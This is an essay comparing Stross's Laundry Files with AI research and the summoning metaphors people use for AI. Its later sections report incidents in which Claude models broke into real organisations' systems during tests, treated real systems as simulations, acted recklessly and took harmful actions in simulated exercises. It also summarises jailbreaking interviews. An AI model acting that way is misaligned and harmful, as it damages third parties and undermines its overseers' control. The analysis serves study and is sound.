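# Charles Stross's Laundry Files as a Metaphor for AI Research That Calls Up Alien Minds

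## The Laundry Files and the rules of their magic

The Laundry Files is a series of novels and shorter stories by the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross. In the series, magic is a branch of applied mathematics, and someone who runs the wrong computation can summon a hostile being from another universe. The Laundry, a secret British agency, contains such accidents and employs the people who stumble into them. The premise invites comparison with artificial intelligence (AI) research, in which developers run very large computations and get systems whose inner workings they only partly understand. How far the comparison holds depends on how the magic works, which Stross describes in unusual detail.

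Stross has degrees in pharmacy and computer science and worked as a programmer before he wrote full time. He began the first Laundry story around 1999. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Charles Stross*, he recalls that his agent enjoyed it but thought it unsellable because no publisher would know which genre it belonged to. A small Scottish magazine, *Spectrum SF*, serialised it from November 2001 to November 2002, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles*. An American small press then published it with a second story, "The Concrete Jungle", as *The Atrocity Archives* (2004). "The Concrete Jungle" won a Hugo, one of the main awards in science fiction, and the agent found that there was a market after all. The series ended on 27 January 2026 with *The Regicide Report*, which Hachette's page for the book (2026) calls the final novel. The series has ten novels, besides novellas and a spin-off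 trilogy, according to In Common's *Series Retrospective* (2026). Stross counts nine in the main story in Charlie's Diary's *Crib sheet* (2026), though the titles add up to ten.

### How a summoning works

Readers learn most of the rules from Bob Howard, the computer technician who narrates the early books. Stross warns that Bob is unreliable, mainly about himself, but in interviews Stross explains how the magic works the same way Bob does.

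Early in *The Atrocity Archives*, Bob explains that ordinary physics is correct, but our universe is one of many, and information leaks between them. A very small number of the others contain things that listen, and they hear mathematics. Stross takes literally the Platonist view that numbers and theorems exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, and he makes the realm where they exist a medium through which the universes can affect each other. Solving the right kind of theorem on Earth sends out waves, and something elsewhere may notice. Stross's short version for Lightspeed is that the creatures "will hear and possibly obey". Practitioners call the discipline computational demonology.

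In principle, it doesn't matter what does the calculating. In Stross's short story *Down on the Farm* (2008), set in the Laundry's psychiatric hospital, doctors control the supply of blank paper and forbid many patients anything to write with, because the patients are computer scientists who could work a theorem by hand on the wall of a padded cell. Computers matter because they are fast. In the account by Stross that Boing Boing (2006) reprinted, Bob stumbled on magic at university through a machine that solves theorems at high speed. Most traditional ritual fails, and the rituals that did work were crude engineering. An instructor tells Bob's training class that the black goat magicians used to sacrifice at midnight did the job in the circuit that a fifty-microfarad capacitor does now.

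An operator needs power and geometry to turn a faint signal into a visitor. The operator sets up two points, an "attractor node" and an "antinode", stands at one and switches on the current, and something appears at the other. A human observer has to be there, so nobody can do it by remote control. If the operator pumps enough power through a grid of the right shape, the waves grow until they tear a hole in spacetime and pieces of two universes merge.

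The operator also needs a way to contain whatever answers. Operators usually place the attractor inside a safety cell, so that the visitor arrives already locked in, and keep spectators within a second boundary. Bob's class watches a demonstration of this with a creature that the instructor describes as too stupid to be dangerous if everyone behaves sensibly. Fred from Accounting, who is on the wrong course and thinks it is a joke, reaches across the barrier. The creature is not sapient, but it comes from a universe where time runs much faster, and its speed is enough to let it map his nervous system and take it over within half a second. Bob attacks the body with a fire extinguisher before the creature can build up its defences. His superiors tell him afterwards that Fred was dead from the moment he crossed the line.

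Containment of this kind overlaps with binding, which means forcing a summoned being to serve or confining it to a body or an object. In *Down on the Farm*, the hospital's robot nurses take their orders from Matron, an old IBM mainframe with a summoning grid attached. A being trapped in the grid supplies what a doctor calls the machine's higher cognitive functions. In a sense Matron is the Laundry's AI, but its intelligence comes from the trapped being rather than from computation, and that being was intelligent before anyone connected it to the machine.

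Two further rules make the magic more dangerous. The first is that brains compute too. Long-serving demonologists develop Krantzberg syndrome, which leaves holes in the brain. The hospital doctor's favourite theory is that anyone who thinks too hard about certain problems performs a tiny summoning inside the skull, and something eats a speck of neural tissue. In a Lightspeed interview, Stross explains the vampires of *The Rhesus Chart* (2014) in much the same way: programmers working on trading algorithms at an investment bank come across a visualisation tool, and those who understand what it shows pick up a parasite they never meant to summon. The second rule is that Turing completeness (the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory) is sufficient for possession. Stross confirmed this in the same interview, in reply to a reader's half-joking question about a deck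 of trading cards. His answer fits the books, where the spread of computing wears reality thin and brings on CASE NIGHTMARE GREEN, the Laundry's codename for the coming period in which magic grows easy and monsters return.

### Turing and P versus NP

In the history given in Stross's *A Primer on Charles Stross's The Laundry Files* (2018), magicians worked piecemeal until Alan Turing made their subject systematic in the 1940s. The real Turing founded much of computer science and broke German ciphers during the Second World War. Stross's Turing also discovered a theorem, never published, that mainly affects a real question called P versus NP.

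P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. A fast method for any one of the hardest problems in NP, called "NP-complete" problems, would prove that they are, because every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

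The Turing theorem provides such a method. Bob says it also refutes the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that an idealised computer can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following rules. That is a separate result, since the thesis concerns what machines can compute at all and P versus NP concerns how fast they can do it. Bob doesn't explain how one theorem does both.

He then gives two consequences of the theorem. The first is sound mathematics. Most encryption depends on problems that are hard to solve and easy to check, so a practical shortcut would break it. The second is invented. The theorem lets a computer generate, in real time, the "Dho-Nha geometry curve", from which an operator can read off the settings for the grid. Nothing in the theory of computation connects quick solutions with alien visitors, and Stross does not pretend otherwise; he covers the gap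 with jargon and jokes. The whole danger therefore lies in one piece of knowledge, which fits in a file and can be rediscovered by anyone clever enough. In the first chapter a mathematician at a software company rediscovers it, and the Laundry sends Bob to wipe the server. Bob implies that the agency had Turing killed, and thinks this was a disgraceful overreaction.

### Lovecraft, spies and the IT department

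The beings come from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer of the 1920s and 1930s, whose characters go mad when they discover that the universe contains powers far beyond humanity. Stross keeps these powers but removes the supernatural. In a passage from *The Fuller Memorandum* (2010) that David McWilliam quotes in his review for Strange Horizons, Bob describes the elder gods as unfriendly alien intelligences that evolved far away and long ago, under different physical rules. They are called gods only because they are too advanced to tell apart from gods. They are hardly motivated by hatred of humans. Stross told Lightspeed that the elder gods once owned this planet and may clear people out of it like vermin, and that many lesser creatures simply like to eat brains.

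Stross has also said that the Cold War, rather than computers, made such monsters frightening to him. When he wanted to write a Lovecraft story in 1992, shops were selling Cthulhu, Lovecraft's best-known monster, as a plush toy. So he combined the monsters with the Cold War, in which strangers thousands of miles away might at any moment decide to burn everyone he knew, for abstract reasons that had nothing to do with them. The resulting story, "A Colder War", was too bleak to continue, so he added office comedy for the Laundry.

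Stross first modelled the series on Len Deighton's spy fiction, whose agents are put-upon employees with superiors they cannot trust. Later books imitate Ian Fleming, Anthony Price and Peter O'Donnell in turn. On the podcast Chasing Leviathan, Stross described the British agencies of Deighton's day as drab, bureaucratic and short of money, and James Bond as nearly the opposite of the recruit they wanted. The Laundry is similarly bureaucratic. Bob faces a board of enquiry after saving his classmates from possession, and his line manager reprimands him for missing the start of a meeting after a night of burglary on the agency's behalf.

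The novelist Ken MacLeod, who had worked in computing, offers the most direct reading of the magic in his introduction to *The Atrocity Archives*. He asks the reader to imagine a place where written words make things happen, where one wrong word can cause havoc, and where the people in charge do not understand what their specialists are doing. Then he reveals that he means the IT department. On this reading, a spell stands for a program, and the horror is a programmer's ordinary knowledge that a small mistake can have very large effects. The comparison works for any software, including software that does not think.

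### *Burn Time*

MacLeod's introduction also contains the best evidence for a closer link with AI. He met Stross around 1996 and recalls him describing a novel in which Turing had solved NP-completeness in the 1940s. In the novel, the secret purpose of the Cold War was to prevent the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding and control, and the nuclear missiles stood ready in case godlike AIs escaped. Stross wrote the book, *Burn Time*. MacLeod read it, admired the idea more than the execution, and reported in 2003 that it was still unpublished.

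Stross's story *Antibodies*, which is not part of the Laundry series, uses almost the same premise. A mathematician proves that NP-complete problems lie in P, and the narrator, an undercover agent whose job was to keep this world from getting that far, empties his bank account and flees. He expects the proof to lead to a runaway AI. His colleague suspects that government laboratories already have two or three weakly superhuman AIs and wishes that their side had killed Turing a couple of years earlier, and in the Laundry books someone does kill him.

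Stross attached two different disasters to one mathematical discovery. In *Burn Time* and *Antibodies*, the discovery leads to machines that outthink people, while in the Laundry Files it lets in demons. The demons fill the same role in the plot as the AIs, so a reader who sees a resemblance is noticing how Stross builds a plot. He encourages the comparison in his 2018 primer, where he calls the coming catastrophe the "Lovecraftian Singularity".

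The evidence does not show that the demons are AIs in disguise. MacLeod does not say that the Laundry grew out of *Burn Time*, and he admits that he is reconstructing Stross's pitch from memory. Stross traces the series to Lovecraft and the Cold War. When Lightspeed's interviewer asked him whether the Laundry resembled *Accelerando* (2005), his novel about living through the Singularity, he agreed that in both the world never goes back to normal, but said of the Laundry that "it does actually feel very different to me". *Antibodies* is also some evidence against reading the demons as AIs, because in it Stross wrote about dangerous AI openly. The AI he had in mind in the 1990s differs from today's, too. His machines wake up because somebody finds a shortcut through hard problems, while developers built today's systems without one, by training them on enormous amounts of data.

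### Three terms from AI research

The best known of these systems are language models, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants or as agents that carry out tasks. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The developers choose the data and the procedure, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

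Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, for example through better training methods or larger training runs. It is distinct from work on making the systems safe, although some projects do both. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. A model can be capable without being aligned. For example, it may be good enough at programming to finish a difficult job and still do it by cheating on the tests meant to check the work.

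## Who describes AI as summoning, and what they mean by it

People often compare AI to summoning, but they hardly ever mention Stross. Some mean that a company may build a powerful AI and then fail to control it. Others mean typing a request that makes a chatbot take on a character. A few chatbot users think they really are in touch with spirits.

Programmers were describing their work as magic decades earlier. *Are at Least Some of Us About to Replace "Programming" wiþ "Invocation"?* (DeLong, 2023) collects examples. The original *Hacker's Dictionary* defined a wizard as someone who knows how a complex piece of software or hardware works. In a standard computer science textbook, Harold Abelson, Gerald Jay Sussman and Julie Sussman compare programs to a sorcerer's spells and warn novices to learn what their conjuring will lead to. Stross, a former programmer, knew this kind of talk. When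 someone in AI sounds like him, shared programmers' jokes are at least as good an explanation as borrowing from him.

### Musk's demon

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the image its best-known form in October 2014, at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said (The Register, 2014). Kedmey (2014) wrote that he spoke with unusual force. Musk recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and added that it "didn't work out". He guessed that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence, and said there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international.

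Musk did not mention Stross, and his imagery comes from ordinary horror stories, with no mathematics or other universes. His point is that the summoner is too confident about controlling the demon, or "binding" it in the Laundry's vocabulary, so he does not say where it comes from.

The media scholar Shira Chess writes in *A Demon in a Box?* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a milder image in 2016. He compared creating AI to creating a genie, which makes it important to get one's commands right. This resembles the alignment problem, since a genie may carry out a badly worded wish exactly as stated.

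### Summoning by prompt

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and people immediately began posting ways to make it break its own rules. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who did this sort of thing in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active posters and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees' workplaces included Microsoft, Google, several universities and a cannabis farm, and many interviewees demonstrated an attack on a model during the call. The researchers then tagged more than 2,000 passages in nearly 27 hours of recordings and built their account of the activity from the tags. This method is good for finding out how people think about what they do, but it cannot measure how common a way of talking is, so the researchers mostly avoid giving numbers.

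Despite the paper's title, the most common metaphor was a fortress. Participants talked about bypassing guards, getting around walls and finding back doors. The next most common treated the model as an object that people can push into a corner. When the interviewers asked what they called the activity, six participants said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming", the security term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One participant each named scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. Someone else spoke of "invoking GPT-3", an earlier OpenAI model. Another talked about subjugating the models, and later asked the interviewers not to name them as the source of that remark.

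Participant P19 gave the fullest account of summoning. P19 liked to call prompts spells and models demons, a habit picked up in Twitter group chats, and explained that you "summon the thing first and then will it to do something". The summoning is the opening prompts, which set the task or describe a scene. The researchers use this remark to explain that hobbyists often count getting the model to obey as success.

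In this picture, the user calls up a character or a situation inside a model that already exists, rather than building anything. If the summoning fails, the user tries another prompt, whereas Musk's summoner gets one attempt and loses control of the result. Musk's remark and P19's therefore have little in common beyond the verb. Inie and colleagues also describe an "alchemist mindset", in which people mix things they don't understand and see what works. Its nearest match in the Laundry Files is magic before Turing.

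Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, works with the same small-scale meaning. In a piece that DeLong quotes, he calls for "grimoires", meaning public libraries of prompts that experts have written and tested.

### Two columns in the *New York Times*

On 5 March 2023 the columnist Ross Douthat published "The Return of the Magicians". The sociologist Jay Livingston (2023), in *New Technologies, Old Attitudes*, quotes its central passage, which groups AI with the current interest in UFOs and the hallucinogen DMT. Douthat sees in all three a desire to "encounter or invent some sort of nonhuman consciousness" that could help people make leaps they cannot make alone, and he compares this to the old idea of binding a djinn or creating a golem. The passage doesn't mention Stross. The phrase "encounter or invent" leaves open whether the consciousness already exists, like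 a djinn, or has to be made, like a golem. Livingston was surprised that Douthat didn't mention how badly such bargains always end for the humans.

A week later, Douthat's colleague Ezra Klein (2023) took up the image in *This Changes Everything*, credited it to Douthat and made it more frightening. He wrote, "The coders casting these spells have no idea what will stumble through the portal." No other well-known line about AI is as close to Stross's premise, with its technical specialists, code that works as a spell, and an opening through which something unknown arrives. Klein says the right metaphors for AI are in "fantasy novels and occult texts", but he doesn't name a novel or mention Stross.

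Klein uses the portal to make a fairly modest point, which doesn't require a visitor from elsewhere. Engineers can explain in general how a language model predicts the next word, but the detail is billions of arithmetic operations that no one can read as an explanation. So the people who build a system can't say in advance what it will be like.

His accusation against the developers is much bolder. He had spent time with them regularly since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018, and he reports that they talk freely about the danger and carry on. He cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put a 10 percent probability on humans failing to control future AI and this causing extinction or something comparably permanent. When he asked developers why they did the work, many eventually told him that they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world.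 The survey supports what he says about the fear, but his only evidence for the motive is private conversations, and he attributes it to "many — not all" of the developers.

Unlike Stross's Bob Howard and the programmers at the investment bank, who had no idea that they were summoning anything, Klein's coders know what they might be doing. That makes them more culpable and perhaps less like people whom a secret agency could take aside and employ.

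### The shoggoth

By mid-2023 a second image from Lovecraft was in wide use. In his fiction, shoggoths are enormous, shapeless slaves that rebelled against their alien masters, the Elder Things. The shoggoth meme shows a language model as one of these creatures wearing a small friendly mask. The body stands for the text-predicting model and the mask for its later training as an assistant. The joke is that this training may have changed very little underneath.

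The shoggoth meme is distinct from the summoning image, though the two are easy to confuse because both draw on Lovecraft, as do the Laundry Files. The drawing shows no summoning, and Lovecraft's Elder Things made their shoggoths for labour, so a shoggoth fits a manufactured mind better than a demon does. The meme is relevant to AI because masters may learn little about what a servant is from its behaviour.

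The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, extended the image to markets and bureaucracies. These too are human creations that no individual understands, and they make complicated societies possible while terrifying the people caught inside them. Farrell treats language models as the newest of these creations, which makes the monster much less novel and somewhat less horrifying.

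### Ghosts and cultists

Some people mean the summoning literally. RealClearReligion's *Demons and ChatGPT* (2025) describes a *New York Times* report about ChatGPT users, many of them technically literate, who believe the chatbot gives them access to intelligent entities in other realms. The article rejects this belief and says ChatGPT has no mind, soul or intention. These users' view is closer to the Laundry Files than Musk's or Klein's is, because they think the being existed before anyone called it.

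The blog post *speaking with ghosts* quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, as writing in October 2025 that research on the leading language models is not about building animals: "It is about summoning ghosts." Like Musk, he uses "summoning" to mean building the model, but his ghost is made from human writing. He describes it as an imperfect replica, a statistical distillation of humanity's documents. He was classifying a kind of intelligence, and the passage contains no warning.

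Michael Cuenco's essay in the magazine UnHerd (9 May 2026) makes the most thorough use of Lovecraft. A month earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws about as well as the best human security teams, and had given access only to some 40 selected organisations. Cuenco links the model's name to the Cthulhu Mythos, as Lovecraft's fictional universe is usually called. He grants that the company may not have intended the reference but says this doesn't matter, which is the weakest step in the essay.

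The rest of Cuenco's argument does not depend on the name. In Lovecraft, he writes, ordinary people who learn the truth about the universe go mad or run away, while the cultists are delighted by it and work to bring the monsters back sooner. He casts the leaders of the AI industry as the cultists. His main example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written one long essay about the paradise that AI could bring and another, "The Adolescence of Technology", about the dangers. Nobody can decline to go through adolescence, so Cuenco reads Amodei as ruling out refusing the technology before the discussion starts.

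Cultists do not usually publish warnings, as Amodei does. Cuenco replies that in warning the public and offering to guide it through the danger, Amodei is doing what a priest does. This is clever, but it would also apply to an honest engineer who thought the technology was coming anyway and wanted it handled carefully. Chess makes a similar comparison, but only about people who want technology to advance however much it harms people or the environment. She likens them to ancient cultists courting a demon in the hope of favour in the next world.

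Cuenco never mentions Stross, but he too combines Lovecraft with nuclear deterrence, which Stross says the Laundry Files grew from. Cuenco hopes that bankers, security services and chief executives will restrain AI out of fear for what they own, as fear of atomic war restrained the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Who names the Laundry Files

Writers on AI risk who mention the series are hard to find. LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of AI risk developed, and the blogs around it may contain passing remarks, but no well-known essay on the subject builds on the Laundry Files, computational demonology or CASE NIGHTMARE GREEN. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and other prominent writers in that circle have fears that would suit one of Stross's plots, but that alone is no reason to credit them with the comparison.

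Mentions by readers are easier to find but slight. In a 2018 MetaFilter discussion of a talk Stross gave on AI, *Dude, you broke the future*, one commenter joked that none of it mattered because CASE NIGHTMARE GREEN would happen first. The programmer Simon Willison recommended the novels on his blog in 2016 for their Lovecraftian threats and British bureaucracy. A reader who thanked Stross on the forum Hacker News recommends them as an onboarding guide for any big company. These are people in technology who know the books well, and they mostly seem to enjoy the office comedy.

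The title of Schlesinger's personal essay, *Demon Oriented Methodology*, is the closest match to Stross's phrase. Schlesinger argues that the relevant comparison for AI is summoning demons, not any modern technology, because AI tools offer great value and unknowable dangers. This argument for using demonology as a guide to using AI could have come from books much older than Stross's.

### Stross on AI

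Stross himself has described a real computation, bitcoin mining, as a summoning. Miners' computers race through enormous numbers of guesses to find one that passes an arbitrary test, and the winning guess is called a proof-of-work. In a remark that Willison quoted in November 2018, Stross described each proof-of-work as a contribution to "a vast distributed summoning ritual" that powers a demon-soul. He was turning the premise of the Laundry Files into a joke about wasted electricity. He was not talking about AI, though someone could make the same joke about training a language model.

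When Stross does talk about AI, he talks about companies. In "Dude, you broke the future", a talk he gave at the end of 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, he argued that we already live with artificial intelligences in the form of corporations that pursue their own goals. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes everything else to do it. He largely blamed the present state of the internet on the decision in the 1990s to fund the public web with advertising.

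MetaFilter readers liked Stross's talk, though some disputed its analogy between corporations and AI. One pointed out that a corporation has to adapt to laws, customers and other corporations, whereas the paperclip maximiser is meant to have an arbitrary goal and ignore everything outside itself. Another thought Stross was calling any large system an AI. Both objections have some force, but the analogy still explains his priorities, since he thinks the dangerous thing already exists in the form of corporations.

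Stross has made similar remarks elsewhere. In November 2017 he wrote that a startup's use of machine learning to get people addicted to apps was so unethical that it ought to be a crime worldwide, although he generally dislikes banning technologies. Six years later he complained that rich technologists who read 1980s science fiction "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He said that novelists are entertainers and that nobody should spend billions building what they invent. In May 2026, posting on Hacker News as cstross, he told readers never to believe that *Accelerando* is optimistic about technology or "pro-AI". By the end of that novel, humanity is extinct except as simulations or memories in something arguably not alive.

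Stross has been hostile to much of what the AI industry does for years, but in these remarks he does not say that AI developers summon demons. His complaint about road maps is also a reason not to read the Laundry Files as a forecast.

### The dispute over occult vocabulary

Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, thinks that magical ideas about AI have already affected national policy. Reviewing Adam Becker's book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, he compares the believers with the alchemists who won the support of Emperor Rudolf II. Klein's summoning coders are one of his examples. Farrell says that people in the Biden administration expected AI to begin improving itself in a feedback loop soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips. He relies partly on off-the-record conversations, which nobody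 else can check.

The objection is serious, but it only partly applies to the summoning image. The fantasy Farrell describes is mostly one of salvation, ending in immortality and limitless wealth, and a government that believed in it would want to get there first. Musk, by contrast, used the image of a demon to argue for regulation. Farrell also says that Klein's coders see themselves as casting spells, but the spells came largely from the columnists. The developers told Klein that they were afraid. Expectations that looked extravagant to Farrell in June 2025 looked less so ten months later, when the Mythos announcement led central banks to check their defences.

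Chess raises a different worry, about who has power over whom. People who picture a demon in a box think about the struggle between the demon and the magician. They may forget the people outside the AI company, who never agreed to what it is doing and will live with whatever it decides. In his talk about corporations, Stross makes much the same complaint without using magic as a metaphor.

The best defence of the summoning vocabulary is that everyday language misleads people too. Users say that a chatbot "refused" or "understood" because they have no other words for a conversation, and this encourages them to trust it as they would a person. Several of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about this. Hardly anyone would confuse a demon with a colleague, so someone who describes a chatbot as a spirit would probably notice the mistake in trusting it like a person. P19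 made a related point, that magic words help "keep yourself honest" and stop you from believing your own hype about the models.

The defence works for P19, who knows that it is a game. It works less well as the audience grows, because a demon, though not human, has intentions, and usually bad ones. Someone who switches from saying that the model "wants to help" to saying that it "wants to get out" has replaced one unproved motive with another. The word "demon" also doesn't protect the ChatGPT users who already believe that something is speaking to them from another realm.

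## Calling up a mind by computation: what fits and what misleads

The accident that brings Bob Howard into the Laundry is the closest thing in the books to what an AI developer does, so it is a fair test of the comparison. As a graduate student in computer science, Bob writes a program that draws fractals, patterns in which a short formula produces detail at every scale. He thinks he is only making pictures, but the geometry is dangerous. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the algorithm almost summons a monster into Wolverhampton, a city in the English Midlands. Another wiki, Tropedia's *The Laundry Series*, identifies the monster as Nyarlathotep, one of Lovecraft's gods. The Laundry stops Bob in time and makes him work for it.

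The developer of a language model begins by choosing an objective, a number for the computer to make as small as possible. The usual objective measures how poorly the network predicts human text. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of one in four, about 0.69 for one in two, and zero for certainty. The computer then uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each of the network's billions of numbers would affect the penalty, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It does this over trillions of words. The resulting model is good at continuing text but may well answer a question with more questions. The developer therefore trains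 it further, first on examples of good answers and then by trial and error, raising the probability of answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check.

Bob and the developer both have to run the computation to find out what it will produce, because their code doesn't describe the result. Bob's code contains a formula for a curve but no description of a visitor. The developer's code contains a penalty and a rule for reducing it, but nothing about how the model should behave if, say, a test turns out to be broken.

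The metaphor fits the risk less closely. In the Laundry Files, running the program is enough to create the danger, whereas a trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it and connects it to something. But developers do this well before they sell anything, during later training and testing, when the model writes commands that a computer carries out. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during the kind of security test that the company regularly runs before releasing a model.

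The comparison starts to fail because Bob's program only contacts a mind that already exists, whereas training shapes the model. A different formula might have reached a different creature, or nobody, but it would not have altered Nyarlathotep's character. A developer who changes the training text, the objective or the ratings gets a different model. Developers can also put a copy of a model back into the same situation with one detail changed, which a demonologist cannot do with a demon. Anthropic's investigators did this repeatedly to find out what would have stopped the break-ins.

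The order of events differs too. In the premise that Stross gave Lightspeed, somebody solves the right theorem and then something answers. People built language models without first solving such a theorem. The calculus behind the models is centuries old, and nobody has a theory that predicts in detail what a training run will produce. The theorems have come afterwards. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).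 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In the books, people need dangerous mathematics to call up a mind, and that mathematics is rare. The order is reversed with AI, because people already have the mind and now use it to look for the mathematics.

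### A mind from somewhere else

Summoning requires a being that already exists, and this holds in Stross's stories even when a computer is involved. In *Down on the Farm*, Bob says that the hospital's mainframe needs its trapped being because artificial intelligence is still fifty years off, which implies that people in Stross's world summon minds when they can't build them.

A mind that people build could still be strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that companies grow AIs rather than craft them, and so get minds with drives that nobody chose. They rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and a taste for sweet food helped, because sweetness meant energy. People ended up with that taste, and once they knew enough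 chemistry they invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides practically no energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go the same way. It rewards behaviour, so it can reinforce any drive that produces good behaviour at the time, and that drive may lead to very different behaviour once the AI has more options. Training on human text doesn't reassure them, because a system that predicts what a drunk will say has to know a lot about drunkenness but doesn't have to be drunk, any more than an actor playing one does.

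The argument that these minds are familiar starts from the same text. To predict human writing well, a network has to learn what people mean by honesty, cheating and kindness. Further training can then pick out a character that people have described many times. Evolution couldn't use written descriptions to shape minds, but a developer can explain in English what they want to a system that already has the concepts. On this view, Andrej Karpathy's image of a ghost made from humanity's documents fits better than a demon.

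Some experiments suggest that training on the right material can make a model behave better, which is hard to imagine with Nyarlathotep. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that older Claude models behaved better after training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

The September assessment has evidence for both sides. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 kept interpreting signs that its surroundings were real as features of a simulation, which allowed it to carry on. When the investigators showed the same signs to other copies of Mythos 5, without the history, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. People often reason this way too. But the investigators also examined the activity inside the network, and found weak evidence that the model's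 statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. If a model's English can differ from the computation that produces it, then a familiar manner isn't proof of a humanlike mind, which is also the point of the mask in the shoggoth meme.

Henry Farrell, who extended the shoggoth metaphor to markets and bureaucracies, would drop the idea of an alien mind altogether. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups the models with print, markets and library catalogues as ways of using what other people know. A market price reduces many facts about supply and demand to one number that buyers can act on. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's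 answers.

They describe an intelligent agent as something that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and devises new goals. They allow that some future AI might do this, but say that language models are no more agents than card catalogues were. People take the models for agents out of habit, because stories have always passed on knowledge through invented characters. Chatbots are successors to characters like Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and presumably Cthulhu.

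Their account of where a model's abilities come from is a good corrective to the summoning image, which leaves out the people behind those abilities. Later evidence counts against their claim about agency. In the incidents that Anthropic studied, models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later corrected that conclusion and stopped. This behaviour involved perceiving, acting and revising. The only missing element was new goals, of which Anthropic found no evidence.

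### Hostility

The worst summoning in *The Atrocity Archives* took place in a parallel world. There the occult branch of the SS, hoping to win the war, called up what seemed to be a frost giant out of Norse legend. It was really something much older that fed on heat, and it destroyed the Earth. Bob goes through a gate to this frozen world with a team of British special forces to rescue Mo O'Brien, a logician whose research has come close to the dangerous mathematics. The soldiers leave a nuclear bomb behind to clean up. Bob realises, very late, that the giant is counting on the explosion for the energy it needs to break into Bob's universe, where there is far more heat to eat. He stops the bomb from going off.

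The giant is hungry, and clever enough to use its enemies' precautions for its own ends, but it doesn't need to hate anybody. Yudkowsky described a similar danger in 2008 when he wrote that an AI need not hate or love people to destroy them, since they are made of atoms it can use for something else. So the criticism that summoning stories always assume malice doesn't apply to this one. The story does assume that the giant has an appetite that its summoners didn't give it and that has nothing to do with what they asked for.

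In Anthropic's incidents, each model was assigned an exercise, to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up it did, and it attacked real organisations. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. The two failings it identified were the biased reasoning about simulations and recklessness, a readiness to keep working at the task even when this could do harm. No model pursued anything except its exercise, tried to hide what it had done or worked with another model, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

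The evidence for recklessness is fairly strong, because it doesn't rest on the models' own explanations. The investigators edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then ran the model again from that point. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

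Anthropic has an obvious interest in a verdict of recklessness rather than something worse. It has engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that more favorable account in September, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

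If the verdict stands, these models resemble Bob more than any other character in the Laundry Files, because he too was absorbed in a technical problem and did not ask what else it might be connected to. The comparison is too generous to the models, since Bob had no warning and Mythos 5 had plenty, and it does not lessen the harm to the organisations they broke into. But it does affect the remedy. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had reason to think it lacked authorisation, whereas telling the frost giant the same thing would have achieved nothing. Training may also help. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so their behaviour in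 a real situation is harder to predict.

### Binding

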